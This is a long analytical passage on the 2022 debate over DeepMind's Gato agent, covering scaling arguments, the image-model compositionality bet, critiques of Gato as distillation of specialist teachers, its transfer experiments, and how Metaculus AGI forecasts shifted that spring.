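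Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought they still had general problems with things such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

That bet would have settled little, because determined testers will find failures whether a model is wrong one time in three or one time in a thousand. "The same kinds of error" is also too broad to show much improvement, since a single remaining mistake is enough to keep a category like physical reasoning on the list. How often a model fails, and how quickly that rate falls as models grow, is much better evidence about scaling.

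In a second Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander argued that failures in small models are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters, GPT-3 had roughly a hundred billion, and the brain, by what he called an irresponsible guess, has 100 trillion. By those numbers GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, so its somewhat bad reasoning hardly shows that a larger model must fail. The comparison with the brain is very loose, but the point applies strongly to Gato, which was about the size of GPT-2 and had trained on little text.

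Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the result weakens the argument that silly mistakes reveal a missing mechanism, since nobody thinks that a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered that an AGI ought to improve on human weaknesses, not share them. That is a reasonable standard for a finished AGI, but it doesn't show that silly mistakes imply a missing mechanism.

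The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accused Marcus of changing the meaning of "intelligent" so that matching human ability was no longer enough. The accusation is partly fair, because Marcus had complained that Gato doesn't work like the brain or learn like a child, and neither would matter if it could do what people do. But he had also complained about its ability, saying that nobody could trust it with important tasks.

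When Alexander and Marcus eventually exchanged probabilities, they disagreed less than their rhetoric had suggested. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, so even he thought a new paradigm more likely than not. Marcus gave a 90% chance that one would be needed. They differed more about symbol manipulation. Marcus gave an 80% chance that it would be part of the answer, and compared this with 34% for Alexander. The 34% overstates Alexander's estimate because it includes his 10% chance that AGI would not descend from deep learning at all.

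Marcus's best evidence that week was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models by 442 authors. They found that larger models did better on many tasks but not all, and concluded that some tasks would need new approaches "rather than scale alone". This is the right sort of evidence because it compares models of several sizes on the same tasks.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name something that even a "GPT-10" would do poorly without new ideas. Marcus replied that it could not watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was merely bigger managed it. This prediction was much more useful than another list of current models' mistakes.

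### The bet on image models

Alexander also made a $100 bet about compositionality with a reader called Vitor, who thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, or a llama with a bell on its tail, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

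DALL-E 2 managed none of the five. In September 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced that Google's Imagen had managed three. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots in the prompts. Readers disputed the result, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. They clearly accepted only the cat in a top hat and split evenly over the llama. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

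Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, argued that five prompts were too few for a test and that Alexander had based his claim of victory on the best of the several models he tried. Winoground was already available as a proper test. It requires a system to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while no model did much better than chance.

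Marcus also objected to allowing ten attempts, and a short calculation supports him. A model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$$

of getting at least one good picture in ten. If the prompts were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have a slightly better than even chance of winning the bet.

The next rounds were close. In January 2024 Surge credited DALL-E 3 with two of the five scenes. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, complained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the red basketballs looked orange. The community forecast on the site Metaculus had given a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but the question resolved as No. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while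 Alexander gave it three.

The final result was much clearer. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that on 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, so the generous rule allowing ten attempts no longer mattered. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. A model that drew each scene correctly half the time would get all five right at the first attempt in only one of 32 trials on average.

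In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row to draw a line of five unusual characters, including a three-headed bear. Alexander himself had found that a longer prompt failed. But models could soon draw harder scenes. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Marcus had used "horse rides astronaut" in 2022 as a standard example of what such models could not draw.

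The outcome counts against Vitor's prediction and, more broadly, against treating the 2022 errors as signs of a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence that scale alone was enough, because OpenAI changed the design as well as the scale. DALL-E 2 made pictures by gradually removing noise, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into a language model that produces a picture piece by piece. OpenAI did not, however, add the hand-built symbols that Marcus favoured.

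### From "on the verge" to a false summit

Newspapers reported de Freitas's opinion as DeepMind's position. The Daily Mail's *'The Game is Over!'* (2022) reported on 18 May that DeepMind said it was close to human-level AI. DeepMind had not said this, and de Freitas had labelled his claim "My opinion". A guest column in VentureBeat quoted Marcus and LeCun and acknowledged that AGI might be decades away, but concluded that Gato may have accelerated its arrival. The trade press was more careful. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* set out LeCun's objections in full and also explained that de Freitas's hopes were understandable because language models had improved so much with size.

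Later in May, MIT Technology Review published *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, which criticized the coverage of Gato. Its reporter thought the real advance was small but significant: Gato learned many tasks together, while DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero had to forget Go before it could learn chess. Two of Gato's other creators, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to say whether it was leading towards AGI, and Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market. Jacob Andreas of MIT said that making models larger would not give them lifelong learning, the ability to learn something once and apply it to everything else they do. Emmanuel Kahembwe, a robotics researcher, worried that the excitement drew money away from other research.

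The complaint about hype was justified, but it has little bearing on whether de Freitas was right, since a correct forecast can also attract silly headlines. The article also blurred the critics' positions by listing LeCun among those who question whether AGI is possible at all, although he had just written that the field was making progress towards human-level AI.

In August, O'Reilly published *Scaling False Peaks*, an essay in which Henney (2022) compared Gato to a false summit, a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. He thought Gato was at best on the right route and at worst on the wrong mountain. He recalled that researchers in the 1950s had expected machine translation to need little more than a dictionary and some sentence templates. He argued that growth usually forces a change of method at some point, just as Amazon could not run on bigger versions of the spreadsheets that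 a small business can use.

The analogy is a fair warning, but no one can tell from it where the change of method will come. Henney's more specific argument was about efficiency. A child hears about ten million words before starting to talk, far fewer than GPT-3 needed. By his estimates, training GPT-3 used about 1 gigawatt-hour of electricity, around 100 times what a brain uses in a lifetime. These differences between brains and networks are real, but an inefficient system could still match human ability.

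Henney also suggested that progress might come from scaling down, and cited Gato's 1.2 billion parameters as a hint of this. But DeepMind had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, not because smaller networks performed better.

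## The case that Gato only copied its teachers

De Freitas and his critics both treated Gato as evidence about where AI was heading, but other readers thought it was weak evidence for anything. As they saw it, DeepMind had trained one network to imitate programs that could already play games and move simulated limbs. Some of these sceptics expected rapid progress in AI anyway but didn't think Gato was part of it.

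*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Nobody disputed that Gato was trained this way, at least for its control tasks, but people disagreed about whether it did anything more. The way to find out is to look for *transfer*, which is how training on some tasks affects performance on another. Transfer is positive if the other training helps and negative if it hurts. If practice at stacking blocks helped a network learn a new video game, the network would be more than a stacking program and a game program stored together.

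### A folder of models and a script

A machine-learning practitioner made the argument most bluntly in a comment on the essay that had presented Gato as the dawn of early AGI. The practitioner asked how Gato was more of a generalist than a cloud folder containing all the specialist agents and a little script for choosing which one to run. Prompting Gato with a demonstration, the practitioner argued, does the same job as picking a file. In either case the user has to fine-tune a model for a new task, whereas the practitioner thought even a weak AGI would know how to fine-tune itself. Regulars on the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, had been similarly unimpressed, and one called the result three years overdue.

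The comment also proposed a practical standard, that Gato was worth building only if it beat fine-tuning one of the specialists. DeepMind had to train the specialists before it could train Gato, so for a new task it could skip Gato and use the whole budget to fine-tune the specialist whose task was most similar. The specialists were generally smaller too, so each training step would take less compute. This test is demanding but reasonable, and the Gato paper doesn't include it.

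Greene made much the same point for a general audience in The Next Web, comparing Gato to a games console. A console that stores 600 games is different from one game that people can play in 600 ways. He quoted Mike Cook of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who said that writing text and controlling a robot seem very different to us, but that Gato's switching between them is not so different from GPT-3 telling English from Python code. Cook worried that outsiders would wrongly imagine Gato could also make a cup of tea or easily learn another fifty tasks.

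Greene also doubted that AGI would arrive in our lifetimes, but this doesn't follow. If Gato only copied its teachers, it was a poor guide to what other methods would achieve. Kokotajlo, who had called Gato "sub-human-level AGI", said he agreed with the practitioner's assessment but was still alarmed about approaching AGI.

Gato had fewer specialist teachers than its 596 control tasks suggest, because two programs taught it about half of them. According to *A Generalist Agent*, a single agent supplied the recordings for all 254 DM Lab levels, and a single hand-written bot supplied those for all 46 BabyAI tasks. The DM Lab agent had trained on 18 generated tasks and then played every level without further training, so it was already a generalist within its own domain. Some of Gato's scores are therefore less impressive than they sound, because the "expert" it had to match on most DM Lab levels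 had never trained on them.

### Sourbut's version

Oliver Sourbut set out a longer case in *Gato's Generalisation*. He warned readers that he was playing devil's advocate and that his considered view might differ. He expected big advances in the general ability of artificial agents during that decade and the next, but he didn't think Gato was progress in that direction. He considered it no more general than the collection of experts behind it. He allowed that it might be a good new distillation technique, and he would have preferred DeepMind to present it as one.

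Whether Gato was a good distillation of its teachers depends on how it compares with them in size and speed. Sourbut asked for these figures, which the paper doesn't give, and guessed that they would mostly be unfavourable to Gato. He used DQN as a rough guide. This was DeepMind's Atari player from the previous decade, which learned each game by trial and error with a separate network. The later version of DQN had just over a million parameters per game, about a thousandth of Gato's total. It took only the last four frames as input and learned from a quarter as much play per game as Gato's Atari teachers.

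Sourbut's count of DQN's layers adds up to about 1.27 million parameters. One such network for every control task would come to

$$596 \times 1.27 \text{ million} \approx 757 \text{ million}$$

parameters, which is fewer than Gato's 1.18 billion. The calculation is crude. Gato's teachers were much better players than DQN and probably larger networks, while half of the tasks needed only two teachers between them. But it makes Sourbut's guess plausible. Gato doesn't look like a dramatic compression of its teachers, and it has to run its whole network for every action, even in the simplest game.

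Sourbut also speculated that Gato might process each domain along a mostly separate route inside the network. Text, images and joint angles look different as tokens, and each environment arranges them in its own pattern. If Gato used these differences to identify the domain and choose a route, it would literally be a folder and a script. Sourbut suggested training a simple classifier on each layer's activity to see how early the network distinguishes between tasks.

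That experiment would be worth doing, but a positive result wouldn't prove much. Any competent player has to know which game it is playing, even one that uses the same skills in every game. To show that Gato learned separate skills for each domain, researchers would need to find parts of the network that matter for one domain and not for others.

Sourbut did see one important empirical finding in the paper. Fine-tuning was fast when the earlier training included closely related tasks and slow when it didn't, and some earlier training made the result worse. The evidence for this comes mainly from four tasks.

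### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

To test generalization, DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training, each from a different domain. Gato's context window was too short for it to learn a task from its prompt, so the team fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each *held-out task*.

The team wanted to know which earlier training, or *pretraining*, helped most. For each task they compared four starting points: a network pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on the task's own domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights and no pretraining. This took many new training runs, so the team used the 364-million-parameter network, less than a third the size of Gato.

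The first task was cartpole, in which a cart slides along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Pretraining on all the data gave the best results, and pretraining on the task's own domain came second. Pretraining on text and images alone gave no benefit over starting from scratch. This is the paper's clearest case of positive transfer between domains. The transfer probably came from other control tasks, since some of them also involve moving simulated bodies under the same kind of physics.

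In the second task, assembly, a simulated robot arm has to fit one part onto another. The results came out in the same order as in cartpole. The advantage of using all the data was smaller, but it appeared with every number of demonstrations the team tried. Pretraining on text and images alone made the network perform worse than no pretraining.

The third task was to collect apples in one of DM Lab's 3D worlds. Pretraining on other DM Lab levels brought the score close to the maximum of 19, and adding the other domains brought no visible gain. This is weak evidence for the critics, because a network already near the maximum has almost no room to improve. Pretraining on text and images alone did help this time. The team suggested that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for training on photographs to be useful.

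Sourbut thought nearly all of this last benefit came from learning to process images, and proposed a further run without image data to check. He also raised a less interesting possibility, which he called burn-in. Random weights are a bad starting point, and almost any training may improve them. But burn-in can't be the main explanation, because it should also have helped in cartpole and assembly, where text and images gave no benefit or did harm.

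The last task was the Atari game Boxing, where the network with no pretraining did best. The team explained this by saying that Boxing looks very different from the rest of the data. Sourbut described the result as distraction by unrelated tasks. But the network pretrained only on other Atari games also did worse than the one with no pretraining, so unrelated data can't be the whole reason.

On these four tasks, the broadest training gave the best results in two, so the practitioner was too harsh in calling the paper's findings on transfer mostly or entirely negative. A commenter under *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a non-technical explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, was fair to call the gains modest. In assembly and the apple task, nearly all the benefit came from training data in the task's own domain.

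The scoring method also makes small differences hard to trust. During fine-tuning, the team tested each network every 100 steps, averaged the results over 50 runs and reported the highest average it reached. This inflates every network's score, especially for networks whose results vary widely from one test to the next.

Sourbut's main complaint was that four tasks were too few, and that one game was not enough to represent Atari. He also objected to the paper calling the tasks "completely new". Each came from a domain in which the network could be trained on many similar tasks. Success on them shows that a network can handle new tasks in a familiar domain, but is little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar domains.

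### What the robot learned from ten demonstrations

The robot results impressed readers more. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of stacking blocks whose shapes were missing from its original training. Ten demonstrations were enough for it to match the expert, both in simulation and on the real arm. It did best with 100 or 1,000, beating the expert, and slightly worse with 5,000.

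The expert was the agent that had recorded the demonstrations, and unlike Gato, it had not practiced with the new shapes. The practitioner pointed out that the expert's score is the baseline in this test, which is meant to show how far extra training can improve a model beyond it. An earlier project had fine-tuned on recordings of the same stacking task with real robots and obtained broadly similar results.

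In a second experiment, the team wanted Gato to stack a blue block on a green one, though all of its stacking data showed red going onto blue. People recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. After the team fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. An imitation learner trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

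This is the best evidence in the paper that Gato's training was useful for something new. Gato had to overcome a strong tendency to reach for the red block, and its new demonstrations came largely from people. But the comparison can't show which part of the training was useful, because Gato had already been trained to grip, lift and place blocks, while the other network started untrained. A network trained only on red-on-blue stacking, without any Atari, mazes or captions, might have adapted just as well.

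The team ran a comparison of this kind for the unfamiliar block shapes, though only in simulation and with the 364-million-parameter network. An appendix to *A Generalist Agent* reports that the network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. One pretrained only on the DM Control Suite, which contains no block stacking, also beat the network trained on everything, both without fine-tuning and with plenty of it. The team concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when adapting to robot tasks. This is stronger evidence for the critics than any of the four held-out tasks, because stacking was the showpiece of Gato's breadth and narrower training worked better on it.

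### Two readings of the Atari gap

A network trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. The Atari-only network fell short only in games where its teachers had too, so copying could produce a strong player.

DeepMind's explanation was that Gato was too small for everything it had to learn, while the critics' was that unrelated data dilutes training. The practitioner described a range of pretraining options, from a single closely related task, through a family of similar tasks, to everything available, which was DeepMind's approach with Gato. The practitioner thought the evidence favoured somewhere in the middle.

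Both explanations fit the Atari scores, because adding tasks to a network of fixed size leaves less capacity and less training for each task. The team did not try longer training or a larger network for this comparison.

Even if DeepMind's optimistic reading of the 44 and the 23 was right and a larger Gato had caught up, that would only have meant that its other tasks no longer hurt its Atari play. This would be useful for anyone who wants a single network, but Gato still wouldn't have gained anything from its breadth. For that, it would have had to play Atari better than an Atari-only network of the same larger size.

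### Replies to the critics

The first reply was that the folder of teachers doesn't always exist. Kokotajlo pointed out that people had produced the text and images Gato trained on, and that people could also demonstrate physical skills, for instance by flying a drone through a warehouse while developers record the flight. Another commenter added many more cases. The teacher could be a search program too slow for everyday use, or a brittle hand-built program. Its owners might refuse to share it, or someone might have deleted it and kept only the recordings.

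A teacher can also rely on information that its pupil won't have. A developer might train a robot's teacher in simulation, where the program can read the exact position of every object, but need a pupil that works from a camera. One of Gato's own teachers, the BabyAI bot, uses hidden facts about each level to find the best solution, so it would be useless to a player who lacks those facts. Gato learned from the bot's recorded behaviour and scored 75% on the hardest level without access to the hidden facts.

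This reply refutes the claim that Gato could never be more useful than its teachers, but it is less effective as a defence of breadth. A network trained on BabyAI alone could learn from the same recordings, and two earlier systems trained only on the hardest level had both scored higher than Gato there, one narrowly and the other by 15 points. The practitioner answered that everybody was talking about the control results, and that the networks did even better on control when DeepMind dropped the other data.

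Others replied that a network trained to copy experts can outperform them. Someone in the discussion of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* explained several ways this happens. Experts make random slips, and a network that has learned their general policy need not repeat them. One expert may be good at openings and another at endgames, and a network trained on both can combine their strengths. Developers can also remove bad episodes before training, as DeepMind did with Gato's data. According to the same discussion, Gato matched or exceeded its teachers on about a third of its tasks.

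So a copy isn't necessarily worse than its teacher. Still, Gato averaged only 30.9% of the expert score in Atari, so in some domains it was far from surpassing its teachers. These advantages also apply to imitation in general, so a developer could use it to improve each specialist separately and keep the results as a folder of separate models.

Some readers accepted that Gato was distillation and were impressed anyway. In a LessWrong discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, one reader concluded that anyone who can build specialists for hundreds or thousands of tasks can now merge them fairly easily, by turning all their data into tokens and training a transformer on it. This is close to Gwern's point that learning many tasks at once had become easy. On this view, Gato was useful engineering, and Sourbut would probably not have disagreed, as long as nobody called it progress towards general agents.

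The most important reply was that Gato was small. Kokotajlo said he would have been a bit surprised to see much positive transfer in a model that size, trained on so few tasks. He expected significant transfer to appear as developers trained larger models for longer on more tasks. A commenter on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* compared it with early language models. GPT-1 was the best available system at almost nothing without task-specific training, and GPT-2 was often no better than specialized methods. The commenter argued that it would have been a mistake to judge the approach by its first small version rather than by whether it scaled.

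The practitioner granted that transfer might appear with scale, and that some evidence supported this. But nearly everything worth doing improves with scale, so improvement alone doesn't make an approach the best choice. With the same resources, a developer could train a model of the same size on more of the relevant data. The broad model would have to improve faster than this specialized one, and nobody had shown that it would.

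The GPT comparison shows that a generalist can start out behind specialists and later overtake them, but it's a weaker guide to what would happen with Gato's kind of data. The text that GPT-2 learned from was written by people about one connected world, so the same facts and habits of reasoning turn up in recipes, court reports and novels. Programmers made most of Gato's environments separately. The rules of Boxing don't have to resemble the rules of a maze, and a network can be very good at one without learning anything that helps with the other. Transfer between such environments might need a much larger variety of them, as well as a larger network.

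If, as Kokotajlo replied, a network of Gato's size shouldn't be expected to show much transfer, then its weak results don't count for much against large generalists, but Gato also gives little support to the idea that they will work. Kokotajlo could accept this because he based his expectations on the wider record of AI progress. De Freitas could less easily accept it, because he had announced, based on Gato, that scale was the only remaining problem.

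### The result that would have decided it

The two sides made different predictions about something DeepMind could have measured. Let $S(D,N)$ be a network's score on a held-out task, where $D$ is the pretraining data and $N$ is the number of parameters, and where every network gets the same fine-tuning. The benefit of breadth at a given size is then

$$\Delta(N) = S(\text{all data},\,N) - S(\text{own domain only},\,N)$$

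If broad training only stores more copies, $\Delta$ should stay near or below zero however large the network becomes. If Kokotajlo was right, $\Delta$ should rise with $N$ and become positive on most tasks.

DeepMind measured $\Delta$ at only one size, 364 million parameters. It was positive for cartpole and assembly, about zero for the apple task and negative for simulated stacking. In Boxing, neither kind of pretraining helped. DeepMind also compared three model sizes, but it trained all three networks on the full mixture, so the comparison doesn't give $\Delta$ at the other sizes. $S(\text{all data},N)$ rose with size, as the critics also expected, but networks trained on narrower data might have improved just as much.

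A decisive experiment would have combined the two comparisons by training broad and narrow networks at several sizes and testing them on dozens of held-out tasks, including several Atari games. If the benefit of broad training had grown steadily with size, that would have been strong evidence for de Freitas, while a flat or shrinking benefit would have supported the critics. At the rental price that gives a cost of about $49,000 for Gato's final run, pretraining four single-domain networks of Gato's full size would have cost less than $200,000, even if each had trained for as long as Gato did. Adding the practitioner's preferred rival, the nearest specialist with extra fine-tuning, would have cost little more.

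Sourbut also proposed a harder test, writing that meaningful success on tasks truly outside the training distribution would substantially change his mind. The most convincing result would be a network that could perform a task from an unfamiliar domain when given one demonstration in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. A script that chooses among fixed specialists couldn't do this, because none of the specialists would have the skill. Gato couldn't be tested this way either, because a useful demonstration didn't fit in its context window.

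## How Metaculus dates for AGI moved in spring 2022

Forecasters revised their dates for AGI even though DeepMind never ran the experiment that could have shown whether broad training helps larger models. Many of them did so on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate when future events will happen and how likely they are. The site's best-known AGI date moved almost 14 years earlier between early spring and mid-June 2022. Most of that change came in April, before Gato's release, though people often credited Gato. Part of the later change was about what researchers would choose to build rather than what AI could do.

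### Two sets of tests

The date comes from the *weak AGI question*, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which opened in January 2020. It concerns the day someone publicly announces a single AI system that can pass four tests. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes the wording of the first three, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the fourth:

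- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots
- at least 90% on a set of Winograd sentences, which require a reader to work out what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
- a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
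- exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare

The same system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a video game, according to RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* A set of specialist programs with a script for choosing among them would therefore fail, even if each program passed its own test.

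Passing the four tests requires much less than AGI in the usual sense. A typical college graduate could pass them, but a system that passed them might still be unable to do most of a graduate's work. In April 2022 the researcher Ryan Carey warned readers of the Metaculus forecast that the four tasks were already almost solved, and that solving them in one system would not be enough to automate all human work.

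The *strong AGI question*, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020 and is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Again, a single system must pass every test. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a model car from instructions, as a test of robotics, and show expertise in many fields. Longterm Wiki names two of the other benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and APPS, a collection of programming problems.

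### From many forecasts to one date

On a date question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the event is to happen at each time. Metaculus combines these curves into one. The *community median* is the date by which the combined curve gives the event a 50% chance.

Recent forecasts count for more. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from 1, the oldest, to $N$, the newest. Forecast number $n$ gets a weight of $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. If $F_n(t)$ is the probability that forecaster $n$ gives to the event happening by time $t$, the community's probability is

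$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\sqrt{n}}\,F_n(t)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and the median is the date at which $F(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The weights are meant to let the median respond to news before everyone has updated their forecast. On a question with $N$ forecasters, roughly $\sqrt{N}$ have to enter or update a forecast to change the median substantially. The weak question had 354 forecasters on 12 April 2022, so about 19 were enough. By the formula, the newest 19 forecasts carried about 42% of the total weight, and the newest 70 carried about 87%. In a busy week, the median therefore mostly reflected forecasts that had been entered or updated recently.

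### Three starting points for one fall

Accounts of the fall that spring start from three different dates:

- Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the date had moved six years closer, to 2036.
- David Johnston, one of the forecasters, recalled a community date of 2042 in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post from 20 May.
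- RTInsights wrote after Gato's release that the date had just dropped from June 2033 to January 2027.

All three concern the weak question, but at different moments. Leong did not say which question the date came from, but Carey's warning about four almost-solved tasks was a reply to Leong's post and fits only the weak one. The date itself also fits the weak question, for which an answer to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave a median of 2032 on 20 April, compared with 2045 for the strong question.

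A six-year fall to 2036 implies that the median started at 2042, the year Johnston remembered. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the weak median had been October 2042 about a year earlier. So 2042 was the median before the April fall, not just before Gato. Johnston's comment is easy to misread because it mentions 2042 and Gato in the same sentence.

RTInsights named the weak question but didn't date its two figures. Its starting figure, June 2033, matches the median in mid-April. Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that the median had plummeted to 2033 the week before. The blog New Savanna then tracked it daily in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and by 21 April it had fallen to January 2032. Either RTInsights' starting figure was a few weeks old, or the median had risen by more than a year before Gato appeared. The New Savanna log deserves more trust,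 because RTInsights also gave one of Gato's headline figures as 405 tasks when DeepMind had reported over 450.

The table lists these figures in order. The October 2021 figure comes from a comment under Leong's post. The early spring median for strong AGI comes from The Decoder, which dates it only approximately, as "a year ago".

| Date | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
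| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April | 2036 | |
| 18 April | 2033 | |
| 19 April, 2 p.m. | November 2032 | |
| 19 April, 4:42 p.m. | 14 June 2032 | |
| 20 April | 6 February 2032 | 2045 |
| 21 April | 30 January 2032 | |
| *12 May* | *Gato released* | *Gato released* |
| Soon after Gato, day unknown | January 2027 | |
| 19 June | 9 January 2029 | |
| 22 June | 5 March 2029 | |
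| 3 July | 21 March 2029 | |
| July, lowest known value | | 28 June 2036 |
| September | | 30 July 2043 |

The medians were less precise than they look. On 19 April, the median for the weak question moved by about five months in under three hours. On 20 April, the middle half of the community's probability ran from 2026 to 2044 for the weak question and from 2032 to 2067 for the strong one. The weak question's old date of 2042 was still within its range after the fall.

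### How much came before Gato

Between early spring and 19 June, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved about 13.8 years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2029. About 10.7 years of that shift, or 78%, had occurred by 21 April. The other 3.1 years came at some point in the next two months, during which both Flamingo and Gato were released.

The median may have risen again to June 2033 by 12 May, judging by RTInsights' figures. If so, a smaller share of the fall, about 68%, came before Gato, and the median fell 4.4 years afterwards. Either way, at least two-thirds of the fall happened before anyone outside DeepMind could have read the Gato paper.

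The first reaction to Gato seems to have been larger than the lasting one. The median fell by five to six and a half years, to January 2027, and then recovered about two of those years by 19 June. Recency weighting makes such an overshoot likely, because the people who update within days of a surprising paper are often those it surprised most, and for a while their forecasts have most of the weight in the median.

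Less is known about the strong question. If The Decoder's figure dates from just before the April fall, the median date had moved about 12 years earlier by 20 April. It moved up to nine years earlier still by July, its low point, but by September it was back within two years of its April level. Any effect Gato had on this median was therefore either small or mostly gone by the autumn.

### What moved forecasters in April

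Alexander listed DALL-E 2, PaLM and the Chinchilla results as milestones that coincided with the April drop. Chinchilla was the most directly relevant to the dates, because getting more from the same computing power meant that future progress would need less of it.

But Alexander doubted that the three developments were enough to explain the move, which had halved the expected time to AGI from 20 years to 10. He thought the previous decade had contained four or five developments that were just as exciting. The original DALL-E and GPT-3 seemed to him at least as important.

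Alexander suggested that alarm might have spread among forecasters. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the forum's founders, had announced there that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably to kill everyone. Alexander noted that the post contained little new about dates, but that its emotional framing had affected people much more strongly. He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it, and others then treat each new believer as further evidence. An earlier LessWrong debate had already moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percent.

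The number of forecasters had also risen, from 284 to 354 in a month, as Basil Halperin pointed out in a comment on Leong's post. The median could have fallen because existing forecasters changed their minds, or because the newcomers expected AGI sooner. Halperin thought both would be informative, and equally informative in a market where people bet real money. On a site without stakes, however, a drop caused by newcomers could simply reflect who had joined.

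A ten-year fall in the median doesn't mean that a typical forecaster moved by ten years. If all 70 newcomers had forecast after everyone else's last update, they would have held about 87% of the weight, and the median could have fallen sharply without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. This is the extreme case, since some of the earlier forecasters must have updated too.

The date had been this early before. Commenters under Leong's post noted that it stood at 2032 in August and November 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021. One of them, Greg Colbourn, wondered whether it had risen because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, and fallen because forecasters saw PaLM as its equivalent. If so, much of the April fall came from forecasters returning to an earlier view after a year of disappointment.

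### A turn before the spring

The decline may have started before any of these models appeared. One reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, described its plot of the strong question's history as an upside-down V. The predicted date moved later throughout 2021, then reversed and dropped steeply. The reader placed the turn around December 2021 and found it puzzling. Chinchilla, PaLM, Flamingo, DALL-E 2 or Gato could have prompted a turn in February 2022 or later, but all five came too late to explain one in December.

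Another participant thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. The same person suggested that, if the early turn was real, the cause might be that researchers had begun to discuss *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. This improves its results on problems that take several steps, such as math problems.

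The weak question offers some support for an early turn, because its median fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 before the April rush. But a five-year drop is limited evidence when the median had recently risen by 15 years in little more than a year. Even without a clear turn in December, Gato didn't start the decline, because the weak median had already been falling fast for a month when Gato came out.

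### Why one forecaster moved to 2026

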